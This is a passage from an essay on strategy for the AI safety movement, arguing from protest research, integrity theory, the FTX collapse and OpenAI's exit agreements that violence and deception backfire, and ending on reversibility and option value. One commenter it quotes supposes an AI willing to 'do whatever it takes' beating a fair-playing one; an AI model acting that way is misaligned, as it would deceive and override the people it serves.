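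Critics nevertheless blamed the wider movement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. *From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail*, published by Garry's List, also blamed newspapers and politicians for treating extinction as a serious subject for policy. If that view prevailed, the attack would have made it harder to hold a hearing on AI risk, nearly the opposite of what the attacker apparently wanted. But Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics of AI together, and X users pointed out that AI executives had given similar warnings.

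Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this changed opinion or policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) compares a survey that ended in March with one from June and July. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent, while overall views of AI and demand for regulation held steady. This is evidence against a large, lasting collapse in public support for regulation, but too much else happened in those months to attribute any of these results to the attack. The effect of one firebombing may never be known, so the argument that violence backfires has to rely on how AI development works and on evidence from other movements.

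### Why force would not stop AI

That same month, Yudkowsky made the argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wherever it was built, so a ban would have to hold worldwide. Unlawful violence, he argues, can reach only a few people or buildings. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, Google would appoint someone else. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it had been using. If the researcher who was about to find the next important idea died, another would find it a few months later.

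He contrasts this with campaigns where partial success counts. Stopping one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But he argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 percent of humanity. So he thinks people are wrong to assume that an act must be useful because it is terrible, and writes that a parent could kill a hundred puppies without curing their child's cancer.

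This argument differs from his older injunction against trusting one's own case for an atrocity, because it depends on facts about the AI industry and someone with no scruples could accept it. It could also be wrong in ways that the injunction could not. The argument relies mainly on two assumptions.

The argument that violence fails because companies replace people assumes that a short delay is worth almost nothing. But Yudkowsky wants a treaty, which takes time to negotiate. Suppose that each month of delay raises the chance of a treaty arriving in time by half a percentage point. An attack that slowed AI by a week would then raise it by about 0.12 points. The attack would still do net harm if lost sympathy lowered the chance by more than that. So Yudkowsky's case also depends on the claim that violence alienates the public and politicians.

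The other assumption is that an attack affects only its target. A commenter suggested that an attacker may hope to frighten everyone else in the industry. Thousands of frightened engineers would be harder to replace than one executive. But there is little sign that fear has slowed anyone down. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that OpenAI has long encouraged employees to take off their badges before leaving the office, yet the company has kept building models. Frightening one country's engineers would also leave the work to engineers elsewhere. Intimidation would have to be worldwide and sustained to stop AI, and by then governments would be treating it as a war.

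Yudkowsky accepts that law also rests on force, but he says a good state's force is predictable and avoidable, because people know the rules and can expect to be left alone if they keep them. His proposed treaty would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and refused to close it, the signatories would be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants them to announce this clearly in advance, so that no country has to build one to find out how they would respond.

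A commenter objected that states do not always use force this way. In the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be defending norms that the king had broken, so a rebel can be more law-abiding than the state. This is a good objection to equating "lawful" with "done by a government". It is a weaker defense of a lone attacker, whose violence nobody can predict and whose rules nobody has agreed to. The larger practical difficulty for Yudkowsky is that if governments never pass the law he wants, he has shown only that violence is no substitute for it.

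### What happened to violent campaigns

Yudkowsky also claims that statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the mainly violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers sent to disperse it.

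However, campaigns do not choose their methods at random. People may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. Suppose that campaigns of either kind succeed 70 percent of the time against weak governments but only 10 percent of the time against strong ones. If 72 percent of nonviolent campaigns but only 27 percent of violent ones faced a weak government, that difference alone would produce the whole gap between their success rates of 53 and 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for features of the state, such as how democratic it was, and nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often. But no adjustment can include everything that organisers knew about their chances.

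Many campaigns classified as nonviolent also had riots at their edges. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), however, studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found no benefit from having an armed group fight for the same cause at the same time. They found some sign of indirect harm, because fewer people joined the peaceful campaign where there was an armed one.

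None of these campaigns resembles an effort to regulate an industry. Yudkowsky's qualification about functioning police makes the comparison even weaker, since it points to stable democracies, where attempts to overthrow the government are rare. A success rate of 26 percent for armed movements with tens of thousands of members is also no use for estimating the chance that one man with a firebomb will succeed.

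Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests and American elections between 1960 and 1972, is closer to the question. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow compared places where it rained in April 1968 with places that stayed dry. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King was murdered that month, but fewer where it rained, and rain in April should not otherwise affect how people vote in November. Wasow estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

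Wasow's finding is the clearest case of political backfire in this literature, and he proposes that news coverage explains it. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, led newspapers to write about civil rights, while violence started by protesters led them to write about crime and disorder. Coverage of AI shifted in a similar way in April 2026, at least for a few days, when reporters and officials discussed whether warnings about AI were dangerous instead of whether AI itself was.

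Yet *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found that votes on local ballot measures shifted markedly in the liberal direction after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Turnout rose among both Black and white voters. The effect of a riot seems to depend on who is watching and what they already believe. Many Los Angeles residents already sympathised with the rioters' grievances, while the 1968 election depended on white voters across the country, many of whom did not.

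### Losing friends for the group or for the cause

Experiments avoid the problem that campaigns choose their own methods, because the researchers decide who reads about which protest. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read about real or hypothetical protests and then said how they felt about the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a reader from the 50th to the 60th percentile of support. Reading about violent protest lowered support by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12.

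People who cite research on violent protest often overlook the difference between failing and backfiring. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the studies was 80 percent confident that violent protests do not work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. The commenter was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests do work. On these figures, violence wastes an opportunity but might not do any further harm.

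In an experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, about 800 people read accounts of clashes between anti-racist protesters and white nationalists. When the anti-racists used violence, readers became less supportive of them and more supportive of the white nationalists. An attack on an AI company could likewise increase support for the company.

The research that Nittle described is mostly about disruption that doesn't involve attacking people. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some participants read about protesters who marched or held signs, and others about protesters who blocked roads or damaged property. The more extreme the protest, the less participants supported the movement. In five of the six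 experiments, they also became less supportive of its central cause. Participants tended to see the more extreme protesters as immoral, and so identified with them less.

Surveys taken around real protests have mostly found that the group becomes less popular without reducing support for its cause. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, blocked oil terminals in April 2022. Ozden and Glover (2022) surveyed about 2,000 people around the time of the blockades and found no loss of support for climate policies, although many respondents disliked the protesters. By 2023, about two-thirds of Britons had an unfavourable view of the group, according to the polling company YouGov.

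Brehm and Gruhl (2024) found that climate protests in Germany, including acts of civil disobedience, slightly raised concern about climate change. They used a long-running survey whose interviews happened to fall shortly before or after protests, so it was a matter of chance which respondents had seen the news. Among 24,535 people, concern was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, and no group they looked at became less concerned. Thomas-Walters and colleagues reviewed about fifty recent studies in *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025) and also concluded that climate activism generally moves public opinion in its favour, but they found weaker evidence that it changes votes or what policymakers do.

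The experiments may look worse for disruption than the surveys partly because they remove its main benefit, which is attention. Everyone in an experiment reads about the protest because the researcher asks them to. In real life a polite march may get no coverage at all, so the choice is often between a protest that people dislike and one that they never hear of. This makes surveys better for learning whether a tactic was worth using, although experiments are better for learning how people judge it. Surveys can't easily isolate a protest's effect, however, because heatwaves, elections and energy bills may also change opinion at the same time.

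Disruption also changes things other than public opinion. Britain's Parliament created new offences aimed at this style of protest in 2023, and in 2024 a court jailed five people for four or five years for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London. A new government had meanwhile promised to stop issuing licences for new oil and gas fields, which was the group's original demand. It is unclear whether the protests influenced that promise. A movement might therefore keep its public support and get the policy it wanted, but lose some of its freedom to protest in the same few years.

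### Whether extremists make moderates look reasonable

If extreme tactics damage mainly the group that uses them, they might help its milder allies. Sociologists call the extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Haines (1984) studied the funding of the American civil rights movement and found that donations to moderate organisations grew as more radical ones became prominent, apparently because funders preferred to deal with moderates while they still could.

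Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. Some also read about a second group in the same movement, whose aims or tactics were either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, the moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison and people supported it more. Radical aims alone did not increase support.

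Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 for several days, and Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and afterwards. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and much milder environmental group. But the whole country heard about the protests, so the study had no comparison group. People who were already warming to environmentalism may have paid more attention to the news.

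Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, applied this history to AI after the attack on Altman. Duffy reports that McAdam thought the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its radical fringe. If so, the firebombing might have helped the groups that condemned it.

There is reason to doubt this because the effect depends on people telling the moderate group from the radical one, and the experiments made that easy by describing the groups separately. In April 2026 some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and two people who had been involved in PauseAI founded Stop AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, as expecting that people will learn to tell such groups apart. They may, but moderates would not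 benefit until they did.

Blocking a road is also much less extreme than trying to kill someone. Chenoweth and Schock's finding about armed groups suggests that the benefit can disappear or reverse as the flank becomes more violent. People are more willing to join a march if they don't expect violence. For groups such as PauseAI, which need volunteers and meetings with legislators, losing cautious people may hurt more than looking moderate by comparison helps.

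### From roads and riots to AI

Commenters under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* raised several doubts about the evidence as a whole, including publication bias. Researchers may not want to write a paper showing that violence works, and reviewers may not want to approve it. This probably happens to some extent, although the studies of Los Angeles and of riots under undemocratic governments both reached roughly that conclusion and were published. Publication bias is a better reason to doubt the size of nonviolence's advantage than to doubt that the advantage exists.

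The same commenter argued that surveys miss the effects of intimidation. People who fear a violent group may stop criticising it, or give it what it wants, without liking it any better. A survey of ordinary readers would not detect this, because nobody has threatened them. The objection is strongest where a group controls a territory or can keep hurting the same opponents for years. It applies less to an isolated attack on a company with guards, lawyers and a friendly government. After the firebombing, the U.S. attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change policy.

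Many violent movements have also succeeded, though people disagree about which ones to count. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks both won. A commenter added the Weathermen, American militants of the 1970s, some of whom later got good university jobs. Another replied that a bomber's comfortable career doesn't mean the bomber's cause succeeded. Historians may undercount successful violence because victorious rebels can describe it as something else. But estimating how often violence succeeds also requires counting the failures, and most failed plots are forgotten.

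Applying the evidence from these movements to AI is the hardest step. The effect Wasow found worked through an election that a few percent of voters could decide, but public opinion may count for less in AI policy. Climate protesters usually want people to care more about a problem they have already heard of, while campaigners against superhuman AI also need rival states to agree. Studies of road blockades can't show how an attack in San Francisco would affect negotiators in Beijing.

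Some of these differences make violence look worse. Many of the people whose cooperation a safety campaign needs work at the companies it criticises, and an attack on their colleagues gives them a reason to unite against the campaign. A government that starts to see AI as a matter of protecting its companies from terrorists may also become more secretive and less willing to share information with other countries. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has tested them. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, written from outside the movement, called the violence "completely ineffectual", and we can be more confident of that than of any particular way in which violence backfires.

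Whether peaceful disruption sets a cause back is a more open question, and the AI groups disagree about it. PauseAI rejects all lawbreaking. Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted civil disobedience, and Stop AI went on to hold protests aimed at OpenAI. The climate evidence suggests that tactics like these would make Stop AI unpopular without doing much damage to the cause, and might help PauseAI. The surveys leave out the risk that disruption may not stay peaceful. In 2025 one of Stop AI's founders allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

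A group that refuses to discuss violence on its forum protects its reputation and probably discourages some members from drifting towards violence, but it also loses contact with people who ask about it, like the suspect in the Altman case. PauseAI argues that without organised peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody to urge restraint, which seems plausible. Yet the suspect had found two such movements, and one of them told him plainly that talk of violence would get him banned. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalisation has to be an active and continuing effort. Someone would then have to follow up when a new member asks about violence, which is a lot to expect of volunteers who moderate a public chat server.

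## Honesty and kept promises

Few people in AI safety will ever consider throwing a firebomb, but smaller temptations are much more common, such as overstating a result to a funder or breaking a promise that has become awkward. A single act of this kind usually does little visible damage, so it is easy to excuse. An integrity norm is a practice of being honest, keeping promises and behaving the same way in private as in public. People who follow one decide against these small acts in advance, much as people who follow a rule against drastic means rule out sabotage.

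Philosophers disagree about what integrity is. Miller reports in *Integrity* that some treat it as a kind of consistency, while others tie it to a person's identity or to moral requirements. Consistency alone would be of little use here, because a swindler can also be consistent.

An integrity norm requires more than a side constraint, which only forbids actions. People can satisfy a rule against lying and promise-breaking by saying very little and promising nothing. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano remarks that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He adds that an ally who sticks to the letter of their word is only slightly more useful than one with no scruples.

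*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we more easily trust a person who abhors lying than one who only fears being known as a liar. The two look the same while somebody is watching, but the second has a reason to lie whenever they expect to get away with it, and the people around them know this.

### Acting as if everyone could see

*Taking integrity literally* starts from the problem that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. Christiano's solution is to compare the consequences of his options as usual, but to pretend that choosing an option makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

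Suppose a colleague has told him a secret and passing it on would do some good. He weighs that good against what he would have lost if she had known he would pass it on. She would probably never have told him, which is usually a bigger loss than anything he could gain by telling. So he decides as if he did not yet know whether she would confide in him.

Christiano defends this against the objection that it amounts to pretending a choice today can change what somebody believed last year. He argues that people's expectations of him come from evidence, nearly all of which depends on what he is really like. They have dealt with him or with similar people, they have heard about him, and they can partly read his character from his manner. Some can also work out how a person who reasons as he does would behave. This last kind of evidence matters most to people who share his decision theory, in which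 you choose as if you were deciding what everyone who reasons like you will do. People who reject the theory still have the ordinary reputational reasons to act this way.

The rule has exceptions. Christiano gives promises a lot of weight, but other considerations can outweigh them. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal the secret. He thinks these exceptions are predictable enough that nobody who knows the rule would feel cheated.

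*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues that this may not earn full trust, because we may still be suspicious of someone who acts with integrity only for its results. That seems right about a person who recalculates the consequences every time. Christiano says he usually doesn't, partly because being straightforward is much simpler than working out when he could get away with less. He also says he finds the ideal compelling in itself. So in practice he behaves rather like someone who has integrity as a virtue.

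### When allies pay for a lie

Suppose a campaign group can exaggerate a study's findings to gain 5 units of whatever it values, perhaps influence over a bill. There is a 0.1 chance that a journalist exposes the exaggeration, in which case the group loses 30 units. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 30, or 3, so it comes out 2 ahead. But legislators may not remember which safety group told them what, so exposure could also hurt the group's allies. If eight allied groups each lose 5 units, the total damage is 30 + 40, or 70, and the expected loss is 7. The groups together then have an expected net loss of 2, even though the group that exaggerates still has an expected net gain of 2.

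When the chance of exposure is between 5/70 and 5/30, or about 7 to 17 percent, the lie is worthwhile for the group but not for the movement as a whole. This explains why groups that count only their own losses will deceive too often. Below 7 percent, the lie is worthwhile even for the movement, so the model does not prove that honesty is always the best policy.

If all nine groups reason this way, the chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.9⁹, about 61 percent. Each group gains 2 from its own lie but expects to lose 8 × 0.1 × 5, or 4, from the others' lies, which leaves it 2 worse off than if nobody had lied. (This assumes that the damage from separate scandals adds up. A second scandal may do less harm if trust has already gone.) All nine would be better off if they all kept an integrity norm, but each would gain by quietly breaking it. The norm therefore depends on people who keep it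 even when doing so is against their interests, and concern for reputation cannot motivate them to do that.

Christiano argues that making a lie less likely to be exposed would increase the damage if it were exposed, offsetting the lower risk. People treat cheating that was unlikely to be discovered as better evidence of someone's real character. They also see fewer examples of how anyone behaves when detection is unlikely, so they give each one more weight. Punishments for offences that are hard to detect also have to be heavier to deter anyone. If the chance of exposure fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and the damage stayed the same, the movement's expected loss would fall from 7 to 0.7. If the damage rose tenfold, the expected loss would still be 7. The damage can't keep rising indefinitely, because a group can't lose more than everything it has. Christiano accepts that the argument doesn't apply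 to a perfectly undetectable lie, but he thinks real situations rarely come close, since a lie can leak in so many ways.

### Virtue as protection

Ngo goes further than Christiano, claiming that virtues such as courage and integrity protect people from pessimization. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), a talk to effective altruists, divides the movement's history into three periods. At first its members were looking for important ideas that others had missed, and thinking about consequences suited that search. When they began to build organisations and move money, they also needed firm rules, because it became easy to see how a small lie might help. Ngo thinks rules are not enough now that members influence governments, because politics has few clear lines and a shady politician can do enormous damage without crossing one.

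This is what he means by saying that virtue scales better than rules. Each kind of case needs its own rule, and the number of cases grows with a movement's influence. In the discussion under *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, he accepted a comparison with storing passwords. A website that encrypts its passwords is safe until a thief finds the key. If it stores only scrambled versions that nobody can easily turn back into passwords, there is no key to find. Presumably the rule-follower is like the encrypted site, safe until somebody finds a gap in the rules, whereas an honest person isn't looking for gaps.

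Ngo values courage because he thinks AI safety suffered from a lack of it. *What just happened?* argues that researchers were so afraid of publicly criticising powerful people that the community never established who was deceiving it, or deceiving themselves. Ngo includes himself, saying he voted down a colleague's post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also thinks effective altruists were wrong to treat large donations or veganism as proof of trustworthiness. In his view, standing up to powerful people when few others will is much stronger evidence.

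Nobody has tested whether the actions of people with these traits backfire less often. Courage in particular depends on judgment, since whoever threw the firebomb at Altman's house may well have thought it was brave.

Commenters on the talk raised a related difficulty, that "be virtuous" does not specify what to do. Ngo's main example of a movement gone wrong was again environmentalism and its opposition to nuclear power. One commenter replied that environmentalists lacked only some particular virtues, not virtue in general. Another thought that more consequentialism would have solved most of the problem. The second reply is strong in the case of nuclear power. Many of its opponents were sincere and some were brave, but they needed a better comparison between the deaths caused by reactors and by coal. Ngo could answer that honesty includes facing unwelcome figures, but then honesty works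 by making people calculate properly.

In a comment on *Aligning to Virtues*, a consequentialist objected that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to one willing to do whatever it takes. The same could be true of movements. Honesty is an advantage where people can choose whom to deal with and will deal with them again, but it may be a handicap in a single decisive contest. Another commenter asked how anyone would choose the right virtues except by their consequences. Ngo would judge virtues partly by their consequences, but would also trust the cultural processes that produced existing virtues and let different people try out different ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a person should think about when making a decision. In *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction*, Bryan (2025) makes a more modest case than Ngo's, that virtue ethics should supplement rules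 and the weighing of outcomes.

### What the FTX fraud cost

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had said he would give away 99 percent of his wealth, much of it to effective altruist causes. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. He had secretly used billions of dollars of customers' money, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse closed the FTX Foundation, which many had expected to be one of the movement's largest funders, and left some of its institutions "suddenly broke", according to The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism*.

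The philosopher Seth Lazar called it inconsistent to believe that humanity's whole future is at stake and still insist on integrity. *Astronomical Cake* replies that higher stakes don't make fraud more likely to work. The same is true of sabotage. If stealing to give is a bad strategy for an ordinary charity, it is probably bad for a charity that wants to prevent extinction, which also depends on other people's cooperation. The causes that Bankman-Fried supported had been doing well before his money arrived, and they would have survived if Alameda, his trading firm, had gone bankrupt instead of being propped up by fraud.

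A commenter on the essay thought people would find it suspiciously convenient that a theory can give integrity no value of its own and still reach all the usual verdicts, because most of us feel that integrity matters in itself. The essay's defender replied that anyone who isn't an absolutist has the same problem, because they too would permit a lie to save the world.

The best evidence on trust is Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, which covers 1,312 effective altruists surveyed in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Memory could have exaggerated the fall, but the movement's annual survey was already running when the news broke, and its daily ratings fell too. Thirty-eight percent said they were less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism,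 and 31 percent said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, not counting employees of FTX and Alameda. Most of these leaders had no part in the fraud, so this loss of trust is an example of the harm to allies in the model. However, the angriest people may have been especially keen to answer, or may already have left.

Behaviour also changed. By September 2023, about 20 percent fewer people a month were giving through EA Funds, the movement's main pooled funds, than a year earlier. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to charity, fell by about 70 percent. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and brings in many new members, saw no large effect. Deceit caused only part of the declines, because an honest bankruptcy would also have removed Bankman-Fried's money.

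The general public hardly reacted to FTX's collapse. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of Americans really know what effective altruism is, and polling up to October 2023 found no dramatic rise. According to *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, attitudes were worse mainly among people who had heard of both the movement and FTX. The damage was among colleagues and donors, the people a small movement most needs to keep.

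FTX is weak evidence about how often deception succeeds, because undetected deceptions leave no record. Some successful frauds may have paid for good work that people still admire. Scandals can help to estimate the 30 and the eight 5s in the model, but they are almost no help in estimating the 0.1.

People may start deceiving others without deciding to. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, cites research on white-collar criminals who never thought of what they were doing as fraud. Often they weren't thinking about it at all, and everyone around them was praising the results. Christiano's rule would not have helped them, because they would not have noticed they were making a decision it applied to. This is perhaps the best argument for Ngo's position, since a habit of honesty can operate before anyone starts to calculate.

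### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreements forbade them even to mention that they had signed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

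Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed it. Within days OpenAI promised not to take anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks.

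The agreements did harm even before they became public, because people outside the company could reasonably have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints. It is less clear how much the exposure hurt OpenAI. Several of its best-known safety researchers left that month, but the company continued to attract customers and investors. Exposure probably hurts a charity or campaign group far more than a company with a popular product, because such a group has little to offer besides its credibility.

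Kokotajlo is now a standard example of integrity, which a researcher replying to *What just happened?* saw as a problem because someone even more cautious would never have joined OpenAI, and so nobody would have heard of them. The researcher also doubted that most people can keep turning down money and status, because their beliefs drift until the better-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. Another commenter answered that it is hardly a sacrifice to refuse millions of dollars offered for speeding up your own death. Ngo replied that he mainly hoped to influence a few leaders, whose example would make it easier for everyone else.

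### Telling lawmakers plainly

Two campaigning organisations say that bluntness has worked for them. ControlAI, a British group, tells legislators directly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In 2025 it reported that it had briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, and that about one in three of those it met later supported its campaign publicly. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, said that year he had found that people in government took the danger more seriously when he stated it without embarrassment.

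These reports are mainly evidence against the assumption that plain talk about extinction ends the conversation. They don't show that it persuades better than a milder message, because neither group tried both on similar legislators. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who decline, and signing a statement commits them to little. A group with a long list of legislators could learn more by choosing at random who hears the blunt version first.

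### A promise that now endangers people

Suppose a researcher has promised a frontier developer to keep its work confidential, then discovers that a model about to go on sale could help people make a biological weapon. The managers ignore every warning. The researcher would have to stay silent if promises could never be broken, but would have to speak out if all that mattered was saving the most lives.

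Christiano calls his rule an approximation, and applied literally it gives an odd answer here because it assumes that the company can foresee perfectly whether the researcher would speak out. With that foresight, the company might never have hired them, and they would have had no danger to report. A policy of speaking out would then produce no more warnings than a policy of silence, and the researcher would also lose the job. Companies can predict this only some of the time. If they could spot three in ten of the people who would speak out, the other seven would still be there to give a warning.

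The researcher could avoid much of the difficulty by stating the exception before signing. A company that accepts confidentiality "except where lives are at risk" is not betrayed if the researcher later uses the exception. Without such an exception, the researcher can still break the promise openly, after warning the managers, and reveal no more than the danger requires. This damages trust less than a secret leak would.

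The exception also needs a limit. Many people in AI safety think all frontier development endangers everyone, so they could use the exception to justify breaking any agreement with any developer. A reasonable limit is that it covers only dangers they did not know about when they promised. Someone who already thought the company might destroy the world, and signed anyway, can't later use that belief to justify breaking their word. Companies should meet the same standard when they say that changed circumstances justify revising their safety commitments.

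### Silence about one's real view

Nobody has to announce every opinion they hold. Silence deceives when people draw a false conclusion from it and the silent person could easily have foreseen this. Suppose a campaigner privately expects AI to kill everyone but asks a legislator only for a law on transparency. Every word may be true, yet the legislator could leave thinking that the campaigner's worries are mild. If the legislator asks how bad things could get, an honest campaigner has to answer. If the question never comes up, it matters whether the legislator thinks they have heard the campaigner's main concern. (Understating one's fears may also weaken the case for strong measures.)

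The harder case is an employee who never criticises their employer. Ngo complains that Christiano publicly endorsed OpenAI's safety team while working there, and says he could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from that time. Ngo argues that people therefore took Christiano's good judgment as a reason to trust OpenAI. He adds that he and most of the other alignment researchers there did no better.

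Ngo thinks Christiano's rule is part of the problem. Employees who follow it imagine that everyone knows they would never criticise the company, which makes their silence seem harmless because it would mislead nobody. But people don't actually know this, and they trust the company partly because its thoughtful employees seem content, so the silence does mislead them.

Someone who stays silent about their employer can remove most of the false impression this creates by saying publicly, "I don't comment on my employer, so don't read anything into my silence." This is a much smaller sacrifice than open criticism. People who signed OpenAI's exit agreements could not have done this, because those agreements forbade them to say why they were silent.

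## Preferring moves that can be undone

An honest campaigner with firm principles can still be wrong about what would make AI safer. Preferring moves that can be undone can limit the damage. It requires people to notice a backfire in time and be able to respond, but not to foresee it.

### Degrees of reversibility

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, define a decision as less reversible the higher the direct cost of undoing it. You can dye a white cloth black at any time, but turning it white again is much more work. They apply this to effective altruism, which would probably find it hard to go back if it allied itself with a political party, grew very large or relaxed its standards of honesty.

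The cost of undoing a move is only part of what makes it reversible. A company that regrets putting a chatbot online can switch it off the same afternoon. If it had instead published the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model, no amount of money would bring back the copies. So it also matters who has the power to undo the move. How soon a mistake would show matters too, because people won't use an off switch until they know they should.

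Some effects fade without anyone undoing them. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, imagines a group that gets politicians to pay attention to an issue and later decides that this was unwise. If the group stops, the politicians may gradually turn to other issues. Or they might have noticed the issue eventually anyway, in which case the group only made them notice it sooner. MichaelA expects such fading to reduce the effect more than deliberate attempts at reversal, such as asking academics to stop writing about the subject.

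The table applies these tests to five moves that people in AI make or campaign for.

| Move | Who can undo it | What would remain | When a mistake would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing model weights | Nobody, once others have copies | Every copy, including altered ones | Perhaps after months, since misuse can be secret |
| Publishing a warning | The author can retract it, but readers will not forget it | The idea, though attention to it may fade | Perhaps after years |
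| Founding a company | The founders at first, later the board and investors | Its methods, its former staff and the rivals it spurred on | Usually after years |
| Passing a statute | A later majority in the legislature | Agencies, habits and firms that profit from the law | Often after years |
| Pausing a training run | The company, on any day | Lost time and revenue | Within weeks for the commercial cost, perhaps never for the benefit |

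Founding a company is easy to misjudge because it is reversible only at first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a tension at Anthropic, the frontier developer he runs. A leading company can do more to pull others towards safe practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. By then, though, its rivals would have learned from its products, and closing the company would not slow them down again.

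People can often try a limited version of a move before the full one. A developer can give a few outside researchers access to a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. Someone with an alarming discovery can show it to three experts before making it public.

### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the theory while studying the destruction of natural areas, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and, independently, Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974).

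Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. An owner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much each use is worth. Someone who has kept the land can then choose the better use, while someone who decided in advance had to go by the averages. If D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E stands for expected value, the difference is

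option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This is never negative, because a person who knows which use is better can do at least as well as one who had to guess. The result holds even if the person doesn't dislike risk.

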